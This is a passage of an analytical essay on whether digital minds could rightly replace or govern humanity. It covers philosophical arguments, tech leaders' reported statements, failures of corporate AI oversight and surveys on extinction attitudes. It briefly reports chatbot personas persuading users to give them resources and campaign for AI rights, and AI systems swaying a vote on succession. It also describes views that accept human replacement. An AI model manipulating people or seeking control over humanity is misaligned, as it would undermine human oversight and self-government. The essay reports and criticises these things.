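If aliens came to destroy us, we could easily decide to defend ourselves. Bernard Williams finds it harder to decide what to do about aliens who are benevolent, fairly good-looking, and much more successful than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much loyalty to one's own species, or too much cultural independence, leads to conflict, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our customs. This scenario is close to control succession under a kind AI.

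Some humans would want to collaborate and others to resist. Williams compares the resisters to a people, such as the Basques, who defend their identity against a larger group that wants to absorb them. He argues that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have, although we rarely need to mention it because no other species can appeal to a loyalty of its own. He doesn't claim this settles the dispute. Humans and aliens might agree on principles of justice and still be unable to live together, in which case the best arrangement might be to live apart and promise not to attack each other.

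Williams then supposes that these fair-minded aliens conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Someone who tries to judge everything impartially might have to agree, and if she hesitated, she could not be sure her hesitation wasn't another selfish prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

Singer answered in 2009 that he would be on the side that does what is right, and that we should resist the instinct to support our own tribe, "right or wrong". He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever find it necessary to remove humanity, but he would accept our removal if it really were necessary.

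Grau describes another reply, from Savulescu, which puts the comparison with racism more strongly. Racists have usually offered bad reasons for their preference, but someone could favour white people just because they are his own people, without claiming anything about anybody's intelligence. He would be more honest than most racists, but he would still be a racist. If "he's one of us" doesn't justify favouring a race, it's unclear why it should justify favouring a species.

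This is a good objection to treating loyalty as a complete justification. Williams himself admits that preferring humanity could still be a prejudice, despite the difference he found between it and racism. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends the philosopher Shelly Kagan's conclusion that a person can be a speciesist without being prejudiced, but acknowledges that many philosophers find Kagan's own argument for it deeply unsatisfactory.

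But how objectionable loyalty is depends largely on what people use it to excuse. Parents may spend their savings on their own children rather than on strangers, but they may not steal from the strangers' children. This limited loyalty is enough to justify rejecting replacement, because humans can keep their homes and their say in the future without tormenting digital minds. It wouldn't justify creating millions of conscious workers and deleting them when they became inconvenient.

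The balance of power matters too. Williams notes that many people distrust group loyalty in those who dominate others but approve of it, up to a point, in those who are weaker. He doesn't settle why, but one likely reason is that dominant groups tend to use loyalty to keep others down, while weaker groups need it to survive. If so, loyalty to humanity deserves suspicion while people can switch digital minds off at will, but much less once those minds could do the same to us.

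Savulescu also thinks that species membership is arbitrary, since it depends on facts such as who can interbreed with whom. If we discovered that half the people we know are made of silicon rather than carbon, he says, we probably wouldn't be very bothered, so biology can't be what we care about. Grau agrees that biology isn't what we care about, but thinks we would still call our silicon neighbours human, because the everyday idea of a human being is older than genetics and doesn't depend on it.

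If Grau is right, loyalty to humanity might include some digital minds. An uploaded person who still remembered her husband and saw her sister every Christmas could have a fair claim to that loyalty. A mind that a company had just built wouldn't automatically have the same claim, because we would accept silicon neighbours partly for the lives they had shared with us. The new mind could still be owed equal consideration, even if it had no claim to our loyalty.

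### The alien fleet

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, imagines that scientists detect an enormous alien fleet approaching Earth and translate some of its messages. The aliens plan to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. Their technology is far ahead of ours, and they are presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. But we might beat them with a trick, such as a microbe or a computer virus. Alexander asks whether we should use it, and bets that even Page would say yes.

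Alexander doubts that preferring humanity would be speciesist, and asks whether it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. They could have considered English lives as valuable as their own and still had the right to defend themselves. He argues that this is because the basic rights to life, liberty and property outweigh questions about which group is more advanced.

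Savulescu also thinks humans could justifiably resist being killed for the sake of a better world, but he bases this on self-interest. He compares them to a soldier who has a duty to die for his country but may have more reason to desert. As Grau objects, self-interest explains why someone might fight back but doesn't show that fighting back would be morally right. Alexander's appeal to rights is a better defense because it also explains why a bystander should help, and why some of the aliens ought to refuse to take part.

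Superior minds don't seem to gain a right to take our place in the fleet example, but that case is easy because the aliens want to kill us. Suppose instead that the fleet carries refugees whose star has exploded, and they ask for a tenth of the Earth's land. If they matter as much as we do, we probably ought to let them have some, even if it's inconvenient. But if they ask for all of it, they are asking us to die so that they can live, which equal consideration doesn't require.

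A third fleet might bring no weapons and offer to buy the land. The aliens would pay well, and every seller would sign willingly, until nobody could afford to grow food. The aliens would have respected every right on Alexander's list, at least as most legal systems understand property. So those rights protect humans from conquest much better than from gradual disempowerment. People would also need rules about what anyone may buy, or a guaranteed share that nobody could sell.

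Digital minds also differ from the alien fleet because people would have created them. Somebody who builds a conscious mind that needs electricity is responsible for that need, whereas nobody on Earth is responsible for an alien's needs. This gives digital minds a stronger claim to a share of our resources but not to our lives, just as parents are obliged to feed their baby but not to die for it.

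### Who could agree on humanity's behalf

People can give up many of their rights voluntarily, so replacing humanity by force would be illegitimate, but replacing it at its own invitation might not be. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit doubts that humanity would ever offer such an invitation. He argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would have to come about mainly through force or trickery. He adds that people alive now have no moral right to choose extinction for all potential future humans, or against the wishes of the ancestors who struggled to get us here.

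No existing body clearly has the authority to make such a choice. Voters elect governments to run countries for a few years, not to end them, and an AI company's directors answer to an even smaller group. Some enthusiasts don't seem to be seeking general agreement. Vox reported that at a New York symposium Faggella organised, a biologist said humans should merge with AI and let it direct its own evolution, and that only a select group of people would make it through.

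If most citizens voted to let AI systems run the tax office, the losers would have to accept it, as they do other policies they dislike, provided that a later vote could reverse it. But a majority can't consent to someone else's death. Even if 99.9 percent of 8 billion people voted for replacement, the 8 million who refused would have the same rights as if they had won. The majority could give up their own share of power and land, but they would have to leave the minority a fair share of both.

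Unanimity would be much more powerful because nobody alive could complain of being forced. But literal unanimity is impossible, since babies can't consent. Parents decide for them, but only within limits, and signing away a child's whole future would exceed them.

Unanimous consent would do more to justify a peaceful extinction than a comfortable but permanent loss of power to AI. If every adult freely decided to have no more children, and existing children later made the same choice, no later generation would exist to object. If everyone instead handed permanent control to AI and went on having children, the handover would bind people who had no say in it.

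Kulveit would reply that extinction also wrongs the people who could have existed. That depends on whether merely possible people have claims, which philosophers still dispute. His appeal to our ancestors is weaker. Most of them would also have wanted us to keep their religion, and we don't think this binds us, even if we are grateful for their sacrifices.

People would also have to understand what they were agreeing to. Kulveit says that some personas of the chatbot ChatGPT 4o already persuaded people to give them resources, become emotionally dependent on them and campaign for AI rights, without necessarily being any good at moral philosophy. Later systems will be more persuasive. If humanity voted for succession after years of conversation with its would-be successors, the result would be suspect because the systems that stood to benefit could have swayed the vote.

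Kulveit doesn't permanently rule out a handover. He thinks individual humans could become much smarter and wiser while remaining biological, and that humanity as a whole is even further from its limits. If a much wiser humanity chose a handover after reflection, he says, this would be very different from a "handover to moloch". People in this debate use "Moloch" to mean destructive competition that nobody wants but nobody can stop.

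This position is attractive because it doesn't require believing that humans must stay in charge forever. It also makes consent more meaningful, since people who had already solved the problems of war and poverty would not be choosing machines out of desperation. But no one can say when humanity has become wise enough, so opponents could always ask for more time, and supporters could declare humanity ready as soon as they had the votes.

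Some safeguards would help without settling that question. People could hand over one area of government at a time to digital minds, keep the power to take it back, and require several votes a generation apart before making anything permanent. Anyone who refused could keep enough land and political power to live as before. Under these conditions, humanity might never complete the handover, but it would at least learn whether the digital minds still behaved well after fifty years.

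### Humanism without fixed traits

Two humanist positions from 2026 disagree about what people should defend. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", warns that new forms of dehumanisation threaten human dignity and says there is a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human". The Pope signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the condition of workers in the industrial age.

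Samuel quotes that sentence as an example of the most common pro-human response to AI, which she considers inadequate. People who respond this way, as she describes them, believe that certain fixed traits make humans unique, value only humans as they are now, and accept technology that cures disease but not technology that augments the species. She objects that "human" has never been a static category. Farming reshaped people's jaws by changing what they ate, and algorithms are now reshaping their attention. She wants a humanism that distinguishes the changes people should welcome from those they should refuse.

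The philosopher Shannon Vallor, of the University of Edinburgh, calls the older view "the naive version of humanism". Interviewed in Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), she says that humanists have sometimes been wrong about what makes us exceptional, for example when they imagined that other living things had no feelings, intelligence or moral standing. But she regards contempt for humanity as a symptom of a society where people are lonely and exhausted and where institutions and local networks of care have broken down, rather than as the enlightened alternative.

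The criticism may be a little unfair to the Pope. The Catholic Church has traditionally taught that people have dignity because God made them in his image, so their dignity doesn't depend on their abilities or anatomy. Remaining "profoundly human" could also mean treating each other decently rather than refusing every improvement. But the religious argument will persuade only people who share the belief behind it, and it offers little guidance on whether someone should accept a brain implant.

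Samuel and Vallor have a stronger case against humanists who do rely on a list of abilities. If humans matter because only they can reason or write poetry, they will matter less each time a machine learns to do the same. Such a list also excludes some humans, such as newborn babies and people with severe dementia. Kulveit similarly warns that defences of humanity that deny AI's abilities will fail as AI improves, and that it is unsound to flatly deny that AI could be a moral patient.

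But the fact that humanity changes doesn't support replacing it. English has changed so much in a thousand years that few of its speakers can read *Beowulf* without a translation, yet they would still lose something if everyone switched to Mandarin. English changed while parents went on teaching it to their children, and human jaws changed in much the same way, without anybody having to make room for a different kind of being.

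Samuel's idea that we are valuable to ourselves avoids the problem with lists, since it doesn't depend on our being the best at anything. But digital minds could say the same about themselves, so it's a better argument for sharing the world than for ruling it. It also doesn't settle which changes people should accept. Loyalty can survive a lot of change, as it does in families. A woman with a memory implant who still brings up children and argues with her neighbours about the school budget would clearly be one of us. If she later uploaded herself, made a thousand copies and edited out her fondness for children, her neighbours might reasonably disagree about whether she was still one of us.

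## What technology leaders have said

The people who run and fund AI companies have more influence than any philosopher over whether digital minds replace humanity. When they talk about replacement, they may be predicting it, resigned to it, in favour of it or working towards it, but critics often quote them as though they wanted it to happen. Some of the best-known remarks are public only because someone else recalled them.

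| Date | Who and where | What they said | Whose words | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Musk, on Twitter | He hopes humans aren't just a "boot loader" | His own | Fears replacement |
| 2015 | Altman, before co-founding OpenAI | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | His own | Fears extinction |
| July 2015 | Page, at Musk's birthday party | Digital life is a good next step, and people should leave it free | A guest's summary | Predicts and accepts a digital future |
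| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, in a joint statement | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Their own | Oppose extinction |
| June 2025 | Thiel, in an interview | After a long hesitation, yes, the human race should survive | His own | Unclear |
| April 2026 | Page, as Musk testified in court | Human extinction would be fine if AI survived | Musk's memory of 2015 | Accepts extinction, if Musk is right |
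| July 2026 | Musk, to The Economist | Humans may not stay in charge, and nobody can realistically stop AI | His own | Predicts loss of control and is resigned to it |
| September 2026 | Amodei, in an essay | AI companies should coordinate the pace of progress | His own | Wants restraint |
| October 2026 | Musk, in a public post | Spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success for a "biological bootloader" | His own | Welcomes the spread of AI, silent about humans |
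| December 2026 | Musk, on a podcast | Humans may be a bootloader, but he is on their side | His own, in a Chinese translation | Predicts AI dominance, wants humans to survive |

None of these statements shows a leader pursuing humanity's replacement, although most of the speakers have built or funded technology that might cause it.

### Page's argument with Musk

The public knows Page's side of this argument only through other people. The physicist Max Tegmark, a guest at the party where it took place, describes it in *Life 3.0* (2017). He places it in California's Napa Valley on July 18, 2015, and recalls a long debate after cocktails that drew a growing crowd. By his account, Page argued that digital minds would almost certainly turn out well if people left them free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Page thought life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital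 form. He worried mainly that fear of AI would delay this future, or that the military would take over the technology. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about.

The phrase "natural and desirable next step", which writers often attribute to Page, is Tegmark's. He uses it to define a position he calls digital utopianism, which he says Page defended passionately. A Slashdot summary of a Wall Street Journal essay attributes the phrase to Page and misdates the conversation to 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out. Landymore gets the year right but also presents the phrase as what Page argued. Tegmark may have summarised his friend's view fairly, but we can't tell from the phrase exactly what Page thought should happen to humans.

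Page also expected humans to merge with intelligent machines eventually, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation whose sources included two of the guests. He said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that humanity would then be doomed. On this account, Page predicted that unmodified humans would lose their place, but he may have expected people who had merged with machines to be among the winners.

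Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, describes a similar scene but sets it at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence or even consciousness, since that would only be the next stage of evolution. Musk calls human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. When Page accuses him of favouring his own species, Musk answers, "Well, yes, I am pro-human".

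The evidence for 2015 is much better. Tegmark was there and published his account two years later. The Times reporters also give July 2015, although Tegmark may have been one of the two guests they used as sources. Musk placed the conversation in 2015 when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). Isaacson writes that Musk often raised the dangers of AI during late nights with Page, so Isaacson may have confused the party with an earlier argument.

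In April 2026, Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. Neither Tegmark nor the Times reporters mention such an answer. If Musk's account is accurate, Page accepts human extinction, whereas the other accounts show only that he is optimistic about digital life.

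This claim warrants caution because Musk was recalling a conversation from eleven years earlier with a man who no longer speaks to him, and the story supported his case that he had founded OpenAI to be the opposite of Google. He also testified that Page predicted AI would bring utopia, and someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may answer a late-night question about it carelessly. But Musk was under oath, and the answer fits an accusation of speciesism that several accounts confirm. Although the jury rejected his lawsuit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), the dispute was about OpenAI's change from its original structure, so the verdict isn't evidence about what Page said. It seems that Page welcomed a digital future, and that only Musk's account suggests he was content with human extinction.

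It's also unclear whether Page cared if his digital successors were conscious. Over dinner that evening, he told Tegmark that the question of whether machines would necessarily be conscious was a red herring. In Isaacson's version, he asks why consciousness in a machine wouldn't be just as valuable as ours. Those remarks are hard to reconcile, because if consciousness is what makes digital life valuable, it matters whether the machines have it.

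Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist. This can't be the whole explanation, because Musk was already trying to limit Page's influence over AI before that. According to Isaacson, Musk tried to stop Google from buying the AI company DeepMind at the end of 2013, and told its co-founder Demis Hassabis that Page shouldn't control the future of AI. Musk also warned President Obama about AI in May 2015, two months before the party.

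### Musk's bootloader

Musk first used the comparison to express a fear. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes his post of August 3, 2014, which begins, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader". In March 2026, The News International's *Elon Musk* reported him as saying that humans "are just" the bootloader for digital superintelligence. This could be a new remark, or a careless version of the old one that drops the word "hope" and makes his fear look like a belief.

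Musk's tone did change over the years. *Techno-Oligarchen wollen die Menschheit durch ein Maschinen-Zeitalter ersetzen*, a hostile German-language article by Beckman, quotes remarks from 2024 in which Musk expected biological minds to make up less than 1 percent of all intelligence. He suggested they could serve as a backup in case silicon chips turned out to be vulnerable. The following year he wrote that humanity increasingly looked like a bootloader. Musk was describing where he thought events were heading, not recommending it, but Beckman claims he had said, almost literally, that humanity's goal was to create an AI that would replace it.

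The News International's *Elon Musk declares himself ‘pro-human’ in recent podcast on AI and future* reports that Musk called himself "pro-human" on Patel's podcast in February 2026. By July he was forecasting that humans would lose meaningful control within about ten years. Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* reports that he compared the future gap in intelligence between AI and humans to the one between humans and chimpanzees, and told The Economist, "It's hard to imagine that the chimpanzee would be in charge". He put the chance of AI contributing to human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. He had concluded that it was better to keep building AI and hope for abundance, because he thought nobody could realistically stop it.

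In an October post about a "success condition", Musk went further and treated the spread of superintelligence as an achievement. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes this as recasting his old warning, but adds that he was still concerned about safety.

Musk gave a fuller account of his view on a Tablet magazine podcast on December 1. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese edition of the interview, he thinks machine intelligence may come to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, and that humans may be only its startup program. He nonetheless sides with humanity. He would like superintelligent AI to watch over humanity, and people to store copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. He also suggested giving AI the goal of maximising the freedom of action of humanity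 as a whole.

These positions can be consistent if "pro-human" means wanting people to survive and live well, without necessarily being in charge. Musk now seems to expect control succession and to accept it if the AI is kind. He doesn't approve of human extinction in any of these remarks, so Beckman is unfair to describe him as wanting machines to replace us. But his position is also much weaker than what most people would understand by "pro-human", and the comparison with chimpanzees is worrying because they have lost much of their forest to people who mostly wish them no harm.

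Musk's reasons for expecting AI to look after us are not very reassuring. Humans would be useful as a biological backup only until the machines learned to protect their chips. He told Isaacson that an AI built to understand the universe would probably want to preserve humanity because we are an interesting part of it, but such an AI might satisfy its curiosity with a few thousand people, or with recordings of everyone who had ever lived. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he told a court that AI is like a "very smart child". Nobody can control the child once it grows up, he said, but parents can teach it values such as honesty. Teaching values to a machine is the hard part, however, as it was with Moravec's "mind children".

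### What Musk does about it

Musk's conduct does not fit his warnings well. He argued in court that nobody who hopes to profit from AI should control it, because otherwise it could end up "killing us all". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is a for-profit business. When OpenAI's lawyer pressed him, he answered, correctly, that for-profit companies can be socially beneficial, but this contradicts his argument.

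The judge told Musk's lawyer it was "ironic" for his client to create a company in the same field despite the risks. Musk also failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). Metz and colleagues report that in late 2017 Musk planned to take control of OpenAI and turn it into a commercial operation tied to Tesla, his car company.

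Musk's best defence is that others will build superintelligence anyway, so another careful builder can only help. But he told The Economist that his last attempt had backfired. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he had supported OpenAI to offset Google's dominance, but its founding, followed by the departure of the people who started Anthropic, sped up the race he had hoped to slow.

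Joining a race to make it safer can make it more dangerous, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of extinction without Musk's company is 15 percent, the middle of his range. If he joins, his company has a one in five chance of building the AI first, and its AI carries a risk of only 5 percent. But the added competition makes his rivals hurry, raising the risk from their AI to 18 percent. The total risk is then 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 18, or 15.4 percent, slightly higher than if he had stayed out. If his joining had sped up his rivals less, it could have lowered the total. Musk believes he has already accelerated the race once, so he should have a good reason to expect a different result the second time.

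### Altman

Sam Altman has expressed fear of AI as plainly as Musk has. *Making Sense of the Death Race* (If Anyone Builds It) quotes him as writing, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Two years later he published "The Merge", an essay about humans and machines combining. He has also said he assumes his own brain will be uploaded to the cloud.

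A person can fear extinction and still be interested in merging with machines, since they may see merging as a way to avoid losing to them. Altman's remark about his brain concerns only himself, so we can't infer from it what he would want for people who refused to merge.

Vox lists Altman among the "tech heavyweights" who now support the successionist vision. Its evidence is a post in which he told Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, "you cannot outaccelerate me". This sounds like a boast, or a joke, from the head of a company that was already moving quickly. Altman didn't mention replacing humanity, and he later signed a public warning about extinction and agreed that the industry should pace itself. It would be more reasonable to criticise him for helping to drive the AI race while warning about its dangers than to attribute Verdon's philosophy to him.

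### Thiel

In a June 2025 interview, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes, and he also said he wanted technology to transform the whole human body. His hesitation became much better known than either statement.

The rest of his answer suggests an innocent explanation for the pause. He hopes that people will change themselves radically, and he may not have known whether those changed people would still be "the human race". But he may also have had real doubts, or been choosing his words carefully, and the pause alone isn't enough to tell which.

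Thiel's remarks rule out calling him an advocate of extinction, but they don't show what he thinks should happen to people who are happy with the bodies they have. His investments don't show this either. Thiel and his venture capital firm put about £1.4 million into DeepMind soon after its founders began looking for money in 2010, which made him its first major investor, according to Metz and colleagues. But people invest in AI companies for many reasons, most commonly to make money.

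Technology leaders differ on digital life. Page reportedly welcomed it, Musk expects humans to lose control to it, Altman has called it a threat, and Thiel wants better human bodies. Their statements are too different to support Beckman's use of all four as examples of growing misanthropy among technology billionaires.

### Andreessen, Tan and e/acc

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has listed e/acc thinkers as his "patron saints", according to Vox. Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media biography and invested in Verdon's company. Vox treats both as signs that successionism is gaining powerful supporters.

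This is weaker evidence than it looks, because e/acc combines a policy of fast, lightly regulated development with a philosophy about where the universe is heading. Technology investors have an obvious reason to like the policy, and they can support it without believing the philosophy or even having read it. Tan invested in a company that is trying to make very efficient computers, and he will profit if they sell, whether or not digital life replaces humanity.

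Andreessen and Tan still bear some responsibility for associating themselves with e/acc, because Verdon never hid its lack of allegiance to biological life. If a politician put a party's name on his website because he liked its tax policy, voters could reasonably ask what he thought of its other policies. It is natural to ask both investors whether they would still want to accelerate technological progress if they expected it to end in human extinction.

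Vox also reports that Andreessen and Thiel favour independent "startup cities", which corporations would build outside the control of democratic governments. This would be an odd project for anyone who expects the Earth to have no people, though it is compatible with AI running the cities.

Verdon's position is much clearer than his admirers'. He describes e/acc as a "meta-religion" that involves "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. He accepts a future in which intelligence leaves biology behind, and he founded a company to build AI hardware. Among founders, he comes closest to both accepting replacement and working for it, though his slogan expresses indifference to biology rather than a wish to get rid of humans.

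### Leaders who warn about extinction

In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement with hundreds of other researchers and executives. The signatories called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* reproduces the statement.

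Signing the statement is good evidence that a person rejects the kind of successionism in which AI kills everyone, since nobody could sign it sincerely and be content with that outcome. But the statement concerns only extinction, so signing it is no evidence about whether the person wants AI to govern a comfortable and powerless humanity.

Hassabis was already warning about AI in 2012, when Musk told him that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a disaster on Earth. Hassabis suggested adding superintelligent machines to the list of possible disasters, and said the colony would be safe only if the machines didn't follow the colonists there. Musk fell silent, and soon invested in DeepMind to monitor the company's work.

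The DeepMind founders also turned down money for the sake of oversight, which is better evidence of concern than signing a statement. They would sell only to a buyer who agreed to keep their technology out of military use and to let an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million.

Two other founders have said that AI could displace humanity, and neither welcomes the prospect. If Anyone Builds It quotes Shane Legg of DeepMind as putting the probability of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence, told the Guardian that natural selection would favour systems that put their own survival first unless people programmed the first AGIs correctly. Hendrycks makes nearly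 the same argument.

Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's third founder, denied that it was contradictory to both fear a technology and build it. He told the Times reporters that AI would bring huge benefits and that the goal was "to mitigate the downsides", not to eliminate or pause AI. That approach is reasonable for cars, whose makers could study early crashes and add better brakes. It's harder to accept for a technology that his co-founder thought might kill everyone within a year, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

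Amodei's career shows how the same reasoning leads to new competitors. He objected to the commercial direction OpenAI took after its deal with Microsoft, and in 2021 he and about fourteen others started Anthropic to build AI under tighter controls. Two years later Anthropic accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. In September 2026, after Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause unilaterally, he called for the industry to coordinate its pace. He evidently wants companies to develop AI more slowly but isn't willing to withdraw Anthropic from the competition.

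Metz and colleagues regard it as the industry's central paradox that the people who say they worry most about AI are among those most determined to build it. Each believes that he can make it safe and his rivals can't. Overconfidence explains their behaviour at least as well as dishonesty does. Cynics suspect that the warnings are advertising, since a machine that might end the world must be very powerful. That may be part of it, but Altman wrote his warning before he had anything to sell, and Hassabis gave his in private.

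### Promises of human oversight

The companies' early arrangements for human oversight did not work well. DeepMind's ethics board first met on August 14, 2015, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX, about a month after his quarrel with Page. Musk thought the board was worthless, and according to Isaacson, it never met again.

OpenAI's board had more formal power, and in November 2023 some of its members tried to use it to remove Altman because they no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. Investors put pressure on the board, employees threatened to leave with him, and the board gave in within five days. Its legal authority mattered less than the ability of investors and employees to take their money and labour elsewhere.

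In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to bringing outside evaluators into their companies. Outsiders may notice dangers that employees miss or prefer not to mention. They could stop a dangerous project only if the companies gave them the power to do so, and the history of the two boards is a reason to want that power written into law.

Even good oversight of this type would do little about gradual disempowerment, because obedient AI can cause it too. A company's leaders might contribute to replacing humanity even if they sincerely oppose it.

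### Who accepts replacement openly

Apart from Verdon, most of the people who have said they accept replacement don't run companies that build AI. Faggella, who promotes the idea of a worthy successor, is an AI market researcher. At the symposium he held in New York in September 2025, a researcher from one of the major AI companies told Vox's reporter that it would be okay if no humans survived. He reasoned that because AI systems had learned from human writing, the human spirit would in some sense live on. The researcher is unnamed, and nothing suggests that he was speaking for his employer.

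Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the same event. Their attendance shows they were curious but doesn't show they agreed. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told attendees that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, gives the best reason to think the view has reached more powerful people. He told the Wall Street Journal that only a few people in AI think humans should get out of the way, but that they are "positioned in stations of great influence". He has spent decades among such people and has heard the idea at many dinners and parties. Landymore's headline turned this into a claim that top industry figures are secretly hoping AI will wipe out humankind. His article names Sutton, Page and Faggella as supporters. Landymore points out that Sutton doesn't make decisions at large technology companies,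 and Page is no longer Google's chief executive.

Any leaders who accepted replacement would have good reason to keep quiet, since the view would horrify customers, voters and regulators. Vox's reporter could attend the symposium only if she promised not to name anyone except the keynote speakers. Public statements therefore probably understate how many leaders hold the view. That is a reason to ask leaders directly and to survey people in the field anonymously, but not to assume that any particular executive secretly agrees with Verdon.

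## How many people in AI accept replacement

No published survey appears to have asked technology leaders, or a representative sample of AI researchers, whether it would be good or even acceptable for digital minds to replace humanity. Several surveys have asked related questions, mostly whether human extinction would be bad or how likely it is. The best-known figure for people who build AI is Critch's estimate from his own conversations.

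### Surveys that come close

Tegmark came closest to asking people directly whether they accept replacement, in an online survey he ran alongside *Life 3.0*. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports on the first 14,866 participants. He asked whether they wanted superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrived, and which of twelve futures they preferred. He published the answers as charts, which he planned to update as more people responded. The answers describe the people who found the page, many of whom had presumably heard of his book, rather than any particular population.

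In one of the twelve futures, called "Descendants", AI systems replace humanity. In *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a summary from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found, the AIs "give us a graceful exit, making us view them as our worthy descendants". This wording implies that the humans in the scenario approve of what happens, which makes it easier for people choosing a future to approve too. The list also includes futures in which AI exterminates humans or keeps some of them like zoo animals, so people might choose "Descendants" only because it sounded better than those. Others who found it acceptable might choose a future they liked more.

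Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues used much better samples in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). They surveyed 1,232 American adults in 2021 and two more groups, of 1,169 and 1,099, in 2023, and matched each group to the census. In 2023, 71 percent agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect and 38 percent supported giving it legal rights. But 69 percent wanted to ban sentient AI, and 63 percent wanted to ban AI smarter than humans.

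Many of the same people must therefore have wanted to treat digital minds well and also wanted nobody to create them. Those views are hard to reconcile with wanting digital minds to inherit the Earth. But they don't directly show what people think about replacement, since some may have supported a ban because they feared that sentient AI would suffer. The Future of Life Institute polled Americans in 2025 about whether companies should develop superhuman AI. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a clear gap between what leading companies are trying to build and what the public wants. This poll doesn't directly measure views on replacement either, since people can oppose superhuman AI because of jobs or crime without having thought about what should come after humanity.

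Psychologists have asked more directly about extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 percent said yes. The only other answer available was that it would not be bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, let people choose a middle answer when they asked about extinction within the next 100 years:

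| Who answered | Bad | Good | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 Americans | 68.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| 143 people in China | 69.9% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| 251 Americans | 66.1% | 6.8% | 27.1% |

About 42 of these 579 people said extinction would be good. That is too few to support many conclusions about them, and some may have been joking or clicking carelessly. A larger middle group, between a fifth and a quarter of respondents or slightly more, apparently had no strong objection to human extinction, at least when answering a survey.

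None of this shows how people would feel about being replaced. Most participants in the study by Coleman and colleagues imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering, and one of the main reasons they gave for thinking it bad was the loss of all human progress. A gentle succession by digital minds that carried on human science might seem less bad to them, or worse if they disliked the idea of machines taking over more than that of an empty planet.

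Schubert and colleagues asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which step down was bigger. Choosing the step from 80 percent to 100 percent implies that extinction is bad for some reason beyond the number of deaths. In a British sample, only 23 percent chose it.

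The proportion rose to 47 percent when the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. This version is closest to the peaceful dwindling that Shiller recommends, although nobody in it chose to be childless. Removing the deaths seems to have made people think more about the loss of the species. But the effect was weaker in an American sample, where the proportion rose from 19 to 29 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance.

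In one version of their experiment, Schubert and colleagues told people that humanity would have a very long and wonderful future if it avoided extinction, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. In that version, 77 percent of the British sample and 67 percent of the American one thought extinction was uniquely bad. Digital successors might preserve human knowledge and culture, so the result is little evidence of whether people would accept them. A researcher could find out by repeating the experiment with a fourth outcome, in which everyone dies but conscious machines preserve both.

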